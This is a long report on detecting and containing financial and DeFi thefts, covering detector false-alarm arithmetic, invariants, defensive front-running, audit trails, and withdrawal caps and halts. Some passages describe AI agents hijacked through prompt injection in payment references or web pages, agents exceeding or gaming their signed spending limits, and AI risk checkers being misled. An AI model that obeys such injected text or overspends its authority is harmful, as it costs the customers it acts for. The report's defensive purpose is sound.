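Suppose a payment system handles 10 million payments a day, and 1,000 of them belong to attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attack payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. It raises 990 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the operator would need more than 1,000 people to check one day's alarms.

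Suppose the operator adds a second, independent signal that catches 90% of attack payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. If staff check only the payments that both signals flag, they have about 1,140 alarms, of which 891 (78%) are real. Two dozen people could check them, but 109 attack payments would go undetected instead of 10.

### Why a second signal helps more than a stricter one

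If the operator made the first detector stricter instead, matching the pair would mean cutting its false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.0025%, a factor of 200, while still catching about 90% of attacks. This is rarely possible with one kind of evidence. For example, a detector that looks only at amounts can't distinguish a €5,000 theft from a legitimate €5,000 payment at any setting.

Independent signals multiply each other's strength. The odds that an alarm is real are:

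odds after the alarms = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false alarm rate) for each signal

Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first signal multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.005 = 198 and the second by 0.90 ÷ 0.005 = 180. The resulting odds are about 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

The multiplication fails if the same honest behaviour triggers both detectors. Suppose one detector looks for large payments and the other for busy accounts. Both go off when a company pays annual bonuses. If the second detector flags 20%, rather than 0.5%, of the honest payments flagged by the first, about 10,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of all alarms are real. Combining two detectors that use the same data or the same AI model may therefore help much less than their separate test scores suggest.

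Chained attacks give defenders an advantage because each step leaves a different kind of evidence. A strange login appears in the security team's records, and a new payee appears in the payment team's. India's I4C and CERT-In have asked firms to coordinate their security, IT and transaction-monitoring teams closely, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*. The login usually comes first, so a firm can store that warning and use it in the few seconds it has to decide on an instant payment.

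### Simulating a transaction before it takes effect

On a public blockchain, a defender can run a pending transaction on a private copy of the ledger to see every contract it would call and every balance it would change. The defender still needs a way to tell an attack from an honest trade.

Monitoring could look for transactions that resemble past attacks. *GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 69% of DeFi attacks closely resembled an earlier one, and some copies followed within hours. Its tool sorts the steps of a known attack by financial purpose, such as a swap or a loan, and searches other transactions for a similar set of steps. It gives little weight to their order, because attackers can rearrange them. With a comparison that depended on order, the share of missed attacks rose from 3% to 13%.

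In a test with equal numbers of attacks and honest trades, the tool was right 98% of the time. It did less well on unfamiliar cases. When trained on one collection of incidents and tested on another, it caught 77% of the attacks, and with the collections swapped it caught 73%. Forta, an existing detection service, caught about 65% in both tests.

The researchers also ran the tool on about 3 million real Ethereum transactions. It raised 2,679 alarms, of which 738 (28%) were attacks, including 56 that nobody had reported. Another 1,862 were arbitrage and similar trades, and 79 were other false alarms. The researchers then used the senders' trading histories and existing labels to remove the trading bots, which raised the share of alarms that were attacks to 90%. This filter is a second signal of the kind described above, but it could also miss an attack by a thief with a long record as an arbitrage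 trader.

The tool is fast enough for Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, but its slowest comparisons would finish too late on Solana. A typical comparison takes about 0.1 seconds and the longest about 0.7 seconds. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, BNB Smart Chain every 3 seconds and Solana every 0.4 seconds.

Cai and colleagues designed the tool to catch copies, so somebody else has to identify the first attack of each kind. The tool also misses thefts that use stolen keys, because the thief's transaction looks like an ordinary transfer by the owner. It missed, for example, the theft of about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025. Simulation therefore offers little protection against the type of theft that has cost the most.

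*Defending the Peg* (2026) proposes a neural network that would examine the sequence of calls in each pending transaction and block suspicious ones within milliseconds. It would check the public queue, so it would miss private transactions unless the firms that assemble blocks also ran it. Those firms would then decide whose transactions to accept, and a mistake could shut out an honest trader. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* adds that a trusted outside detector becomes a single point of failure.

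### Invariants inside the contract

An invariant is a statement that must always hold, such as "the lender's assets cover its debts". A smart contract can check it while a transaction is running. If it is false, the whole transaction fails and no money moves. The check works even if the attacker routes the transaction privately, because it runs inside the contract the attacker wants to rob.

An invariant check can wrongly pass if the data it uses is false. In the earlier ETH example, a check at the moment of the loan would have used the false price, valued the collateral at $800,000 against a $600,000 debt, and passed. The price fell back only after the trader had left the lender's contract, so nothing triggered another check. The same invariant would have stopped the loan if it had used an independent price.

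Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, tested 23 common types of invariant on 27 past attacks. Their tool, Trace2Inv, used the first 70% of each contract's transactions to set limits, such as the largest normal withdrawal. They then tested the limits on the remaining transactions and the attack.

The best single type of limit blocked 18 of the 27 attacks, and combinations blocked up to 23. Rejecting any transaction that breaks either of two limits catches more attacks, while rejecting only those that break both causes fewer false alarms. One combination stopped 20 attacks and wrongly rejected less than 0.28% of legitimate transactions. Limits on price movements did much worse. One type of price limit wrongly rejected an average of 22% of transactions, because prices also move outside their past range in legitimate trading.

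The 2020 theft of $33.8 million from Harvest Finance shows how such a limit could work. The attacker's deposits raised the supply of a vault's tokens from about 128 million to 179 million within one transaction. Chen and colleagues calculate that a cap of 160 million would have made each round of the attack too small to be profitable. But the cap would also have blocked an honest customer's $35 million deposit, so the owners would have had to raise it as the vault grew.

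Attackers can read a contract's limits and adapt to them, so the study examined whether each blocked attacker could have succeeded with small changes. For the type that stopped 18 attacks, 17 of the attackers could have succeeded this way. Another type, which accepts calls only from ordinary user accounts and not from other contracts, stopped 15 attacks, and none of those attackers could have got round it easily. It rejected only 0.2% of past honest transactions, but honest services could no longer build on a contract that used it. Across five of the most effective types, 84% of the blocks would have held against an informed attacker.

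A specialist can also write an invariant for a single contract. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote invariants for 28 past attacks on Ethereum, and all 28 worked. They could not write one for another 25 attacks within the eight hours they allowed per case. They also knew how each attack had happened, which a developer would not know in advance.

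The 28 thefts add up to $1.07 billion, but two arithmetic errors from 2018 account for about 97% of that. In the larger case, an attacker instructed a token contract to send two recipients so many tokens that the sum exceeded the largest number the contract could store. The sum rolled over to zero, so the attacker passed the contract's balance check. Newer versions of the main programming language for Ethereum contracts catch this error automatically, so the $1.07 billion total is a poor guide to how much invariants would save today.

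Bobadilla and colleagues then replayed 108,637 earlier transactions and found that 98.3% would have had the same result with the invariants in place. But two busy contracts supplied 93% of the transactions. In the other contracts, the invariants changed the outcome of about 19% of transactions. Some of these were earlier attacks or misuse, but about 12% came from contracts where the researchers judged the invariant too strict. One invariant blocked 88 of 93 calls to an investment vault, all from a routine maintenance bot. Replaying past transactions before switching on the invariant would have revealed the mistake.

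Together, three automated tools found only 2 of the 28 invariants. This test is strict because it gives no credit for a different rule that would also have stopped the attack, whereas Chen and colleagues counted any rule that did. The two results suggest that software can already set general limits but that a person still has to know what a particular contract must never do. The AI models available in late 2026 may narrow that gap because they read code much better than the three tools do.

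### Copying an attack to rescue the money

If a pending attack is visible, a defender can copy it, change the copy to send the money to a safe address, and try to get it processed before the original. This is called defensive front-running. The defender doesn't need to understand the flaw, because the attacker's transaction already contains a method that works.

*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) describes APE, a tool that automatically copies an attacker's pending transaction and redirects the money. APE runs the transaction on a private copy of the ledger to find out who would receive the money, then replaces that address. It also replaces any of the attacker's contracts that would stop the copied transaction from working, and then tests the result. This took 0.07 seconds on average.

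In data from August 2021 to July 2022, APE could have copied 13 known attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain. The Ethereum copies would have collected about $74 million. These figures assume that the person running APE assembles the blocks, sees every transaction and can always put their own transaction first.

An outside rescuer would do much worse, because few attacks appear in the public queue. At the rate the BACKRUNNER study found, an outsider would have had a chance at about four of APE's 35 attacks, and competing bots could still drive up the fees. APE also can't copy an attack if the attacker splits it across separate transactions, although an attack that needs a flash loan has to stay in a single transaction.

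Someone could also use the same tool to take profits from honest traders. At least $8.7 million of APE's possible profit on Ethereum would have come from copying traders who were doing arbitrage or closing bad loans. Owners also have to trust a rescuer to return their money. Qin and colleagues suggest paying block producers a reward for rescues. A protocol could publish the reward and a return address in advance, so that a rescuer knows what to do and the owner can recognise a thief.

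### Following money between banks

Network analysis maps accounts as dots and payments as arrows to find suspicious patterns. In the marketplace example, 400 payments went to 20 institutions, each of which saw only a small share of them. If the money then flowed into three accounts at a crypto exchange, a map combining their records would show it spreading out and coming together again.

BIS tested this in Project Aurora with artificial data. It compared fixed rules applied by each bank alone with systems that analysed payments from many banks together. The joint analysis found up to three times as many money launderers and raised up to 80% fewer false alarms. Project Hertha, described earlier, produced a gain of only five percentage points.

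Aurora compared its methods with a simple set of rules, and got its best results by pooling a lot of information. Hertha tested how much a limited view from one payment system added to what banks could already find, so it is probably the better guide to what a bank with good software would gain from a modest amount of sharing. Both used artificial data, and real launderers may change their methods once they know about the monitoring.

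Both projects also looked for money laundering, which can continue for days, while a theft may take minutes. Against a fast theft, network analysis is therefore mainly useful for finding mule accounts beforehand. If the 20 institutions had already identified half of the 400 receiving accounts, they could have held back about $1 million of the $2 million before it moved on.

Sharing payment data exposes people's private information, and an error can spread to every bank in the network. Aurora tested methods that let banks analyse data together while hiding names and details from one another. These methods reduce what a curious employee or an intruder could learn, but they don't help a customer who is wrongly flagged. A bank should treat a shared warning as a reason to check a payment, not to close an account.

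### Checking a changed payee again

A much simpler check would catch many of the thefts through altered records that CERT-In described. When somebody changes a supplier's bank details, another employee calls the supplier on a number from an older record and asks whether the change is genuine. The firm has to keep that older record where the person or software making the change can't edit it, because otherwise an intruder could change the phone number too.

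This takes far less work than checking every payment again, which would have required about 21 full-time employees in the earlier example of a company with 2,000 payments a day. If 20 of those payments go to accounts whose details changed in the past month, and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take five hours a day. The company could reduce that time further by calling once per change instead of once per payment. Honest suppliers who change banks would have to wait a little longer for their first payment.

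Free Press Journal reports that the Indian agencies also recommend verifying payees' names and account numbers, watching for unusual transaction speeds, and removing old or test payment interfaces. Banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number since October 2025. This check catches an intruder who changes only the number, but not one who changes both the name and the number to those of a money mule, because the two then match.

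Speed checks could also look for precautions that attackers take, such as testing a new account with a one-rupee payment before sending a large one. Either payment alone is usually harmless, and an unusual login alone would not justify many alarms, but both payments soon after such a login are much more suspicious.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail can show

Investigators can use the US Consolidated Audit Trail to see whether a trader took a small loss in one market to gain more in another. The SEC describes it as the only source that gives regulators details of orders across markets. Before it existed, regulators had to combine separate records, which was slow and often produced errors.

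The reports arrive too late to stop an attack that takes minutes, but they could help stop the next one if the attacker repeats a method. Live surveillance across markets would need exchanges to share data as trading happens and somebody to pay for a system that could analyse it at that speed.

The trail's cost is already a problem. In 2016 the SEC expected it to be about $55.8 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was more than $248 million. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, blames poor governance and funding arrangements for large cost overruns. The SEC also points to much higher trading volumes than it had expected.

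Privacy is the other main objection. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that some groups commenting on the review the SEC opened in April 2026 called the trail an "Orwellian" threat to investors. By then the SEC had allowed the trail's operators to remove names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators who need a name now have to use other systems, such as one that sends requests to brokers. Removing these details delays identification, but it does little to hide a suspicious pattern of trades and leaves less in the database for a thief to steal, so it seems a reasonable compromise.

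On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed a larger change, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would take over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that now govern it, and Congress would fund it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says firms would still report substantially the same trading data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC hasn't set a date for a final rule.

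FINRA, which supervises US brokers, supports having Congress fund the trail. FINRA (2026) argues in its comments to the SEC that a consolidated trail supports the integrity and resilience of US markets. Public funding would relieve the firms that now pay, but a later Congress could cut the budget.

The proposal would also require most clocks that firms use to time their orders to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Two firms' clocks could still differ by up to 100 milliseconds if one ran fast and the other slow. A trading program can react in much less time than that, so the trail might show the reaction before the trade that caused it. Investigators can often work out the true sequence from other evidence, but software that looks for cause and effect has to allow for clock errors.

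### Identities and records for AI agents

Banks know their customers but often can't tell which software is acting for a customer. If each agent had a verifiable identity, a bank could notice when a known agent suddenly behaved differently or an unknown one used a customer's credentials. Romandini and colleagues describe one scheme, the Agent Network Protocol, which gives each agent a decentralised identifier. The agent can prove it controls this identifier without relying on a central register.

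That proof doesn't show who owns the agent or whether it is honest. Someone with a bad record could create another identifier, as many of the AI sellers in the simulated market described earlier intended to do. An identifier would be more useful if a bank or another trusted firm linked it to a known customer. The bank could tell a shop that it had checked the customer's identity without revealing the customer's name.

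Signed authorisations add information about what the agent may do. In the AP2 payment scheme, for example, a bank can compare a payment with the limits the customer signed. This check will catch a hijacked agent that tries to buy a $900 phone when it only has permission to buy shoes for up to $120, but it will miss one that overpays for the shoes and stays below $120. The bank could catch some of these overpayments if it compared many customers' purchases and saw thousands of agents suddenly choosing the same expensive shop.

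An activity log records what an agent read, which tools it used and what it ordered. Investigators could use it to find the web page that misled the agent. The agent shouldn't be able to edit its log, because otherwise an intruder who controlled the agent could erase the evidence, as the attackers in India did with transaction records. The log should record the agent's actions directly instead of relying on the agent's explanations of them, which can be wrong.

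Allen and colleagues describe trusted computers that can certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. A bank could use such a certificate to confirm that the approved version of an agent had ordered a payment. The certificate would not prove that the program was well designed or that the input was true. Allen and colleagues argue that such assurances will become necessary because safeguards inside AI models won't be enough once agents have access to infrastructure.

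Detailed logs would reveal what people buy, what they search for and perhaps what illnesses they have. Much of the benefit would remain if the customer's own provider kept the full log and the bank received only the signed limits, the agent's identity and the payment order. An investigator could ask for the rest after a theft. This arrangement would weaken live monitoring, though, because the bank would not see a misleading page in time.

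### Sharing failed attempts

When a firm shares details of a failed attack, other firms can watch for similar attempts. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976 and removes names before sharing the lessons. Financial firms could similarly report a blocked test payment, a false change to a supplier's details or an agent that tried to exceed its authority. EU rules already require financial firms to report major incidents and let them report serious threats voluntarily.

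The benefit of warnings depends on how fast they reach other firms. Suppose thieves attack 30 lenders, one a day, and succeed at one in three. Without warnings, they would rob ten on average. If a warning after the first attempt lets the other firms close the gap by the fourth day, the thieves would reach only three vulnerable lenders and rob one on average. If AI agents attack all 30 in one night, the same warning would come too late to stop any of those attacks.

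Reports would therefore have to include details that software can use within minutes, such as a server address or the receiving account. A written explanation of which procedure failed can follow later. GenDetect shows how this could work on blockchains by turning one confirmed attack into a rule for finding similar ones. Firms will share less if they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, so a scheme needs confidentiality and some legal protection. That protection should not excuse a firm from telling customers about losses.

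### How attackers can mislead AI detectors

AI detectors for blockchains work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data, according to Allen and colleagues. Very little such data exists for chained attacks across banks, exchanges and blockchains. Even within DeFi, where researchers have hundreds of examples, GenDetect caught 97% of attacks in one test but between 73% and 77% in another.

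An attacker can also act more like an honest customer. If a detector learns what is normal from recent behaviour, an attacker who changes behaviour gradually may shift that baseline. A language model is also open to prompt injection, for example through a payment reference or an error message. The experiment described earlier, in which attackers manipulated an AI risk manager, shows that a model used for checking can be misled too.

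AI detectors are still useful despite these weaknesses, because a language model can read a contract, a supplier's email and a login record together, which few fixed rules can do. But an operator should be careful about letting the model dismiss alarms. A model misled by an attacker only wastes staff time if all it can do is add alarms. If it can also cancel other detectors' warnings, the attacker has to fool only that model. Fixed limits and invariants are a useful second signal because they apply no matter what any text says.

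### What each method requires

| Method | What it can see | How fast it can act | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pending blockchain transactions that reach the defender | Usually under a second | Block producers, if the check is to cover private transactions |
| Invariants | Calls to one contract and the data it uses | During the transaction | The contract's developers |
| Defensive front-running | A complete attack in a pending transaction | About 0.07 seconds to build a copy with APE | Block producers and someone trusted to return the money |
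| Network analysis across banks | Payments between accounts at many banks | Often hours or days, but it can identify mule accounts beforehand | Banks, payment systems and data protection authorities |
| Rechecking changed payees | Changes to bank details and approvals | Minutes to a day, before payment | The paying firm and its suppliers |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders and trades in US stocks and options | Usually from the next day | Brokers, exchanges and the SEC |
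| Agent identity and signed limits | Which agent is acting and what the user allowed | Before payment | Agent providers, shops, payment firms and banks |
| Agent activity logs | What an agent read and did | Immediately if someone monitors them, otherwise after the loss | Agent providers and their customers |
| Shared near misses | Failed attacks at other firms | Minutes if automated, days if written by hand | Competing firms and authorities |

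## Which halts, limits and kill switches could contain the loss?

A cap on how much money can leave a system in a given time is the most dependable way to contain a theft, because it works even if nobody has noticed the attack or understood its cause. Trading halts triggered by price changes help against crashes and runaway software, but they aren't triggered by a theft that doesn't move prices. Pauses and kill switches can stop an attack completely, but only if somebody uses them in time and they block every route the money could take out.

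### Halts that react to prices

All US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% or 13% below its previous close, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% stops trading until the next day, whenever it happens. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

Individual stocks have price bands. Shares of most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

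US regulators introduced these bands after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A large investor used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, then paused trading for five seconds because the next orders could have pushed the price down much further. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

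Individual stocks had no such pause. Many kept falling for several more minutes, and some traded for a penny while others traded for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide halt didn't take effect because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. The contrast between futures and stocks suggests that even a very short pause can help when buyers have only temporarily withdrawn, though a single recovery can't prove that the five-second pause caused it.

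### Checks before an order leaves a firm

Price halts did not prevent Knight Capital, a US broker, from losing more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new software started an old function that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The function no longer kept count of what it had bought or sold, so it went on sending orders after it had filled the originals. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

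Knight's staff could not quickly find the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but no automatic check enforced it, and the account built up positions of more than $6 billion.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required brokers to prevent this. A broker with access to an exchange must automatically reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker can't leave control of these checks to its customers. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

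MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and its detailed rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders on every venue at once. In February, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gave non-binding guidance on the checks that firms must run before sending an order. These limit an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often an algorithm may repeat itself. ESMA expects hard blocks that traders can't override, and recommends warnings at lower levels. An earlier review, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, found that firms' practices varied and were not always robust.

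Two points in the guidance are especially relevant to AI agents. Firms should apply their limits to an order's total as well as to each piece, so that software can't get past a limit by splitting the order, as in the earlier example of the agent with a €900 bill. A running total would also have caught Knight's loop. The second point is that a firm that gets its algorithm from a supplier must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, so if an agent runs on an AI company's servers, the firm needs its own way to cut the agent off from the market.

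Trading venues may also face stricter duties. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) includes draft rules on circuit breakers, which would require venues to have trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

None of these measures would have reacted to the theft from Spandana, the Indian lender, because it did not involve a trade or a market price. Price halts and order checks restrict trading, so a defence against theft also needs limits on outgoing transfers.

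### Pauses, delays and caps in DeFi

An emergency pause switches off some of a smart contract's functions until somebody restarts them. Many DeFi projects let holders of a special token vote on such decisions, but a vote can take days. Lido, which lets people earn rewards by helping to run Ethereum, therefore allows named committees to pause its contracts immediately for a limited time, as Lido's *CircuitBreaker* explains.

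A pause can still come too late. Resolv, which issues a dollar stablecoin called USR, took about three hours to pause after it learned of an attack, according to Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit*. A theft in a single atomic transaction is over before anyone can respond, so a pause can save only what is left. This may be why the statistical model of past DeFi attacks described earlier showed no strong evidence that pause functions reduced the harm.

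A time delay on large withdrawals can work without a quick reaction. If the lender in the earlier ETH example had held large loans for an hour and then checked the collateral again, the price would have been back to normal and the lender could have cancelled the loan. However, honest borrowers would also have to wait, and some need the money to stop another lender from selling their collateral.

A rate limit lets ordinary withdrawals through at once and blocks or holds only what exceeds the cap. ERC-7265, a 2023 proposal for an Ethereum standard, would send all of a protocol's outgoing tokens through one extra contract. If too much leaves within a set period, that contract either rejects further withdrawals or holds the tokens for later. The check runs inside the transaction, so it can stop part of a theft carried out in a single transaction.

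A borrowing cap also limits the damage when another check fails. In June 2025, an attacker found that a price in one of Resupply's lending markets had rounded down to zero. The contract multiplied the attacker's debt by this price, so any loan appeared safe. According to Resupply's post-mortem, the attacker could borrow only up to the market's limit of 10 million reUSD, the project's dollar stablecoin. The cap limited the loss even though its designers had not foreseen the error, but $10 million was still a large loss for a project of that size.

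A withdrawal cap reduced the loss when an attacker struck Hydration, a DeFi platform in the Polkadot group of blockchains, on 3 December 2026. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that the attacker forged a price update and borrowed against the inflated collateral. Antipov (2026), in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*, puts the forged price at $2 billion for a single token. The attacker took about $2.23 million, but Hydration's Withdrawal Limiter held back other assets, and the team used about $4.91 million of them to repay the fraudulent loans. If these two sums cover everything the attacker borrowed, the limiter saved about 69% of it.

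The people who run a blockchain can also freeze stolen assets. In May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of the computers that process Sui's transactions blocked those from the thief's addresses, which froze about $162 million. They later voted to move that money without the thief's signature. Critics fairly objected that the operators could use the same power against anyone, including at a government's demand.

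In several recent cases, defenders froze only part of the money:

| Case | What the attacker took out | What defenders held back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus | About $60 million | About $162 million | Sui's operators ignored the thief's transactions |
| Neutron | $1.8 million | Up to $7.7 million | Operators paused two blockchains |
| ApeChain | $9.87 million | 130 million APE tokens | The team froze tokens and paused the blockchain |
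| Hydration | $2.23 million | About $4.91 million | A withdrawal cap, then a pause |

In all four cases, the attackers moved money across a bridge to Ethereum, which has far more operators and no routine way to freeze its currency. Defenders therefore need to freeze the money before it crosses the bridge, and a cap on transfers across the bridge would give them more time.

Freezing a whole blockchain also stops everyone else who uses it. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that operators paused Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, for about 24 hours after the attack. Defenders can freeze funds more selectively when they know the thief's address. Astera, a DeFi lender robbed of about $820,000 in October 2025, says the Linea blockchain's security team froze 46% of the stolen money. Rescuers recovered the rest.

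### Holding, limiting and recalling bank payments

Where the rules allow it, banks can hold a payment instead of sending it within seconds. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay only helps if staff or software flag the payment before it goes through.

A hold on first payments to new payees works even if nobody has noticed anything suspicious. If the marketplace in the earlier example had never paid the thieves' 400 accounts before, a 24-hour hold would have delayed every payment until after the next daily comparison with its sales records. The thieves could add the accounts a day earlier and wait, but that would give the marketplace a day to notice 400 new payees. An honest new seller would wait an extra day for the first payment only.

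Limits on single payments are easier to get round. After thieves stole hundreds of millions of reais through a technology supplier in 2025, Brazil's central bank capped each transfer by some payment firms at 15,000 reais, less than $3,000. A thief can respond by sending more payments, which is easy with software, so such a cap works best with a limit on the daily total. Firms can also limit how many new payees they accept. If all 82 receiving accounts in the Spandana theft were new payees, a bank limit of 20 new payees a day would have forced the thieves to spread the payments over five days.

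A recall is a request for the receiving bank to return money that has already arrived. That bank may need the account holder's consent or a legal order, and it can return only what is still in the account. If thieves move out half of the remaining money every ten minutes, one-eighth is left after half an hour and almost nothing after two hours. Recalls are therefore much more useful if the receiving bank blocks the account before examining the claim, provided that an honest customer can quickly get a mistaken block removed.

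### What a cap of $5 million an hour would save

Suppose a crypto exchange lets no more than $5 million leave in any clock hour, and its staff need four hours to notice and stop a theft. If the theft begins at 1:00 and ends just before 5:00, it spans four hourly windows, so the thief can take at most $20 million.

If the theft begins at 12:59 and ends at 4:59, it touches five windows. The thief takes $5 million in the last minute before 1:00, another $5 million just after, and the same again after 2:00, 3:00 and 4:00, for a total of $25 million. When the response time is a whole number of windows, the limit is:

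largest loss = cap × (response time ÷ window length + 1)

A rolling window, which always counts the past 60 minutes, prevents the extra $5 million loss. The thief would then have to wait a full hour after taking each $5 million.

A lower cap reduces the possible loss but makes honest customers wait longer. If customers ask for $100 million during a panic, the exchange needs 20 hours to pay them all. The table uses clock hours and assumes that the cap covers every withdrawal:

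| Cap per hour | Largest loss, four-hour response | Largest loss, one-hour response | Time to pay out $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $2 million | 100 hours |
| $5 million | $25 million | $10 million | 20 hours |
| $20 million | $100 million | $40 million | 5 hours |

If the response takes four hours, cutting the cap by four-fifths also makes customers wait five times as long. Cutting the response time to one hour reduces the loss by 60% without delaying anyone. An exchange that finds its cap too strict for customers should therefore work on its response time first. It should also measure that time on a Saturday night, because the attackers in India preferred weekends and holidays.

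The exchange also has to choose whether to set the cap in tokens or dollars. A cap of 2,500 ETH equals $5 million when ETH costs $2,000, but $10 million if the price doubles. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, an audit finding, criticises a contract for this reason and argues that people probably could not update its limits fast enough. A cap in dollars avoids the problem but needs a price oracle, and an attacker who made the oracle underprice the tokens could take more of them. The exchange's contract could enforce both caps, which would hold the attacker to the lower one.

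### Can a halt make things worse?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. On 7 January, prices reached both limits within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night. The two limits were so close that traders had good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The US limits are further apart, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm. The magnet effect is therefore a good reason to space limits widely, but not to abandon them.

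A withdrawal cap can cause a similar rush, because whoever asks first gets paid first. An exchange could instead collect an hour's requests and pay everyone the same share. If customers asked for $20 million under a $5 million cap, each would get a quarter of their request, no matter when in the hour they asked. Danielsson and Uthemann's model gives some support for slowing exits. If a limit made AI traders no more likely than humans to get out in time, the tipping point in the earlier example would fall from 30% to 20%, so a weaker system could survive. But the model doesn't include traders who leave early because they expect the limit.

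An attacker may also trip a breaker on purpose. Zellic warns that anyone with enough capital could do this with large transfers, holding other users' funds hostage until an administrator steps in. Someone with $5 million could deposit it in the exchange above, withdraw it, and use up the hourly withdrawal limit for little more than the fees. The exchange could prevent this by subtracting recent deposits from withdrawals and by capping each customer separately. With a limit of $250,000 per customer, the attacker would need 20 accounts. A breaker that slows withdrawals also gives a blackmailer less power than one that stops them.

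Even a justified halt can hurt borrowers, because they can't repay or add collateral while prices fall. For this reason, the DeFi lender Tydro planned a four-hour grace period for its restart after a precautionary pause, according to The Defiant's *Tydro Keeps Markets Paused After Chaos Labs Flags Suspected Nation State Attack*. During those hours, borrowers could repay or add collateral without losing what they had already pledged.

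Halting one market can push trouble into others. In April 2026, users of the DeFi lender Aave withdrew everything available in three major assets after one token failed. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* reports that the pressure then moved to assets that people could still withdraw. The available amount of one of these, a token representing ETH held with Lido, fell by $455 million in seven hours. Withdrawals of the first three assets had stopped because the available funds ran out, but an official halt could have the same effect. At Resolv, borrowers could still use the damaged USR as collateral because an oracle kept valuing it at $1, which cost other investors about $6.2 million more, according to Four Pillars. A pause at Resolv alone could not have stopped lenders elsewhere from accepting the tokens.

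US stock exchanges all apply the same halt at once. DeFi lenders have no common authority, but each could automatically stop making new loans against a token when the token's issuer imposes a pause. They should still let borrowers repay, because repayments reduce the lender's risk.

Attackers may also target the pause key, the credential that triggers a pause. If they get it, the damage depends on what else the key can do. At Pots Money, a governance account created a billion tokens and exchanged them for $5.71 million. At Neutron, someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and gained control of applications that held $9.5 million. A thief whose key can only pause a service for a limited time could interrupt it but take nothing. Requiring several people to approve a pause makes the key harder to steal but slows the response, so it seems better to let one or two people pause and require more to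 restart.

A halt also fails if assets can leave by another route, as Binance found when it suspended withdrawals but not the signing service behind them. The ApeChain attacker used a bug to double a balance 28 times in one transaction, from 1 token to 268 million, and moved about half of them out through the official bridge before the team froze the rest. The cap should therefore apply at the last point that all outgoing assets must pass, such as the signing service or the bridge. If there are several exits, they need a cap on their combined total as well as individual caps. In July, OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed a stablecoin system that combines caps for the whole system with caps for each asset, account, route and channel.

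### Breakers for several markets and for AI agents

US securities markets can coordinate halts because the exchanges follow common rules under one regulator. Nobody has similar authority over banks, crypto exchanges and blockchains together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the same difficulty for AI agents. A firm can stop every agent it runs itself. In a marketplace shared by several firms, stopping all the agents depends on agreed rules, and on the open internet there may be nobody who can do it.

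Halting all these systems would probably do more harm than most thefts, because it would also stop wages and margin payments. A temporary hold on the suspected money is more practical. For example, a bank that discovers a theft could notify the crypto exchange that received the payment. The exchange could then block withdrawals for 24 hours while still accepting further deposits from the same source. This would need a secure way to send such requests, legal protection for the exchange and a quick appeal for customers.

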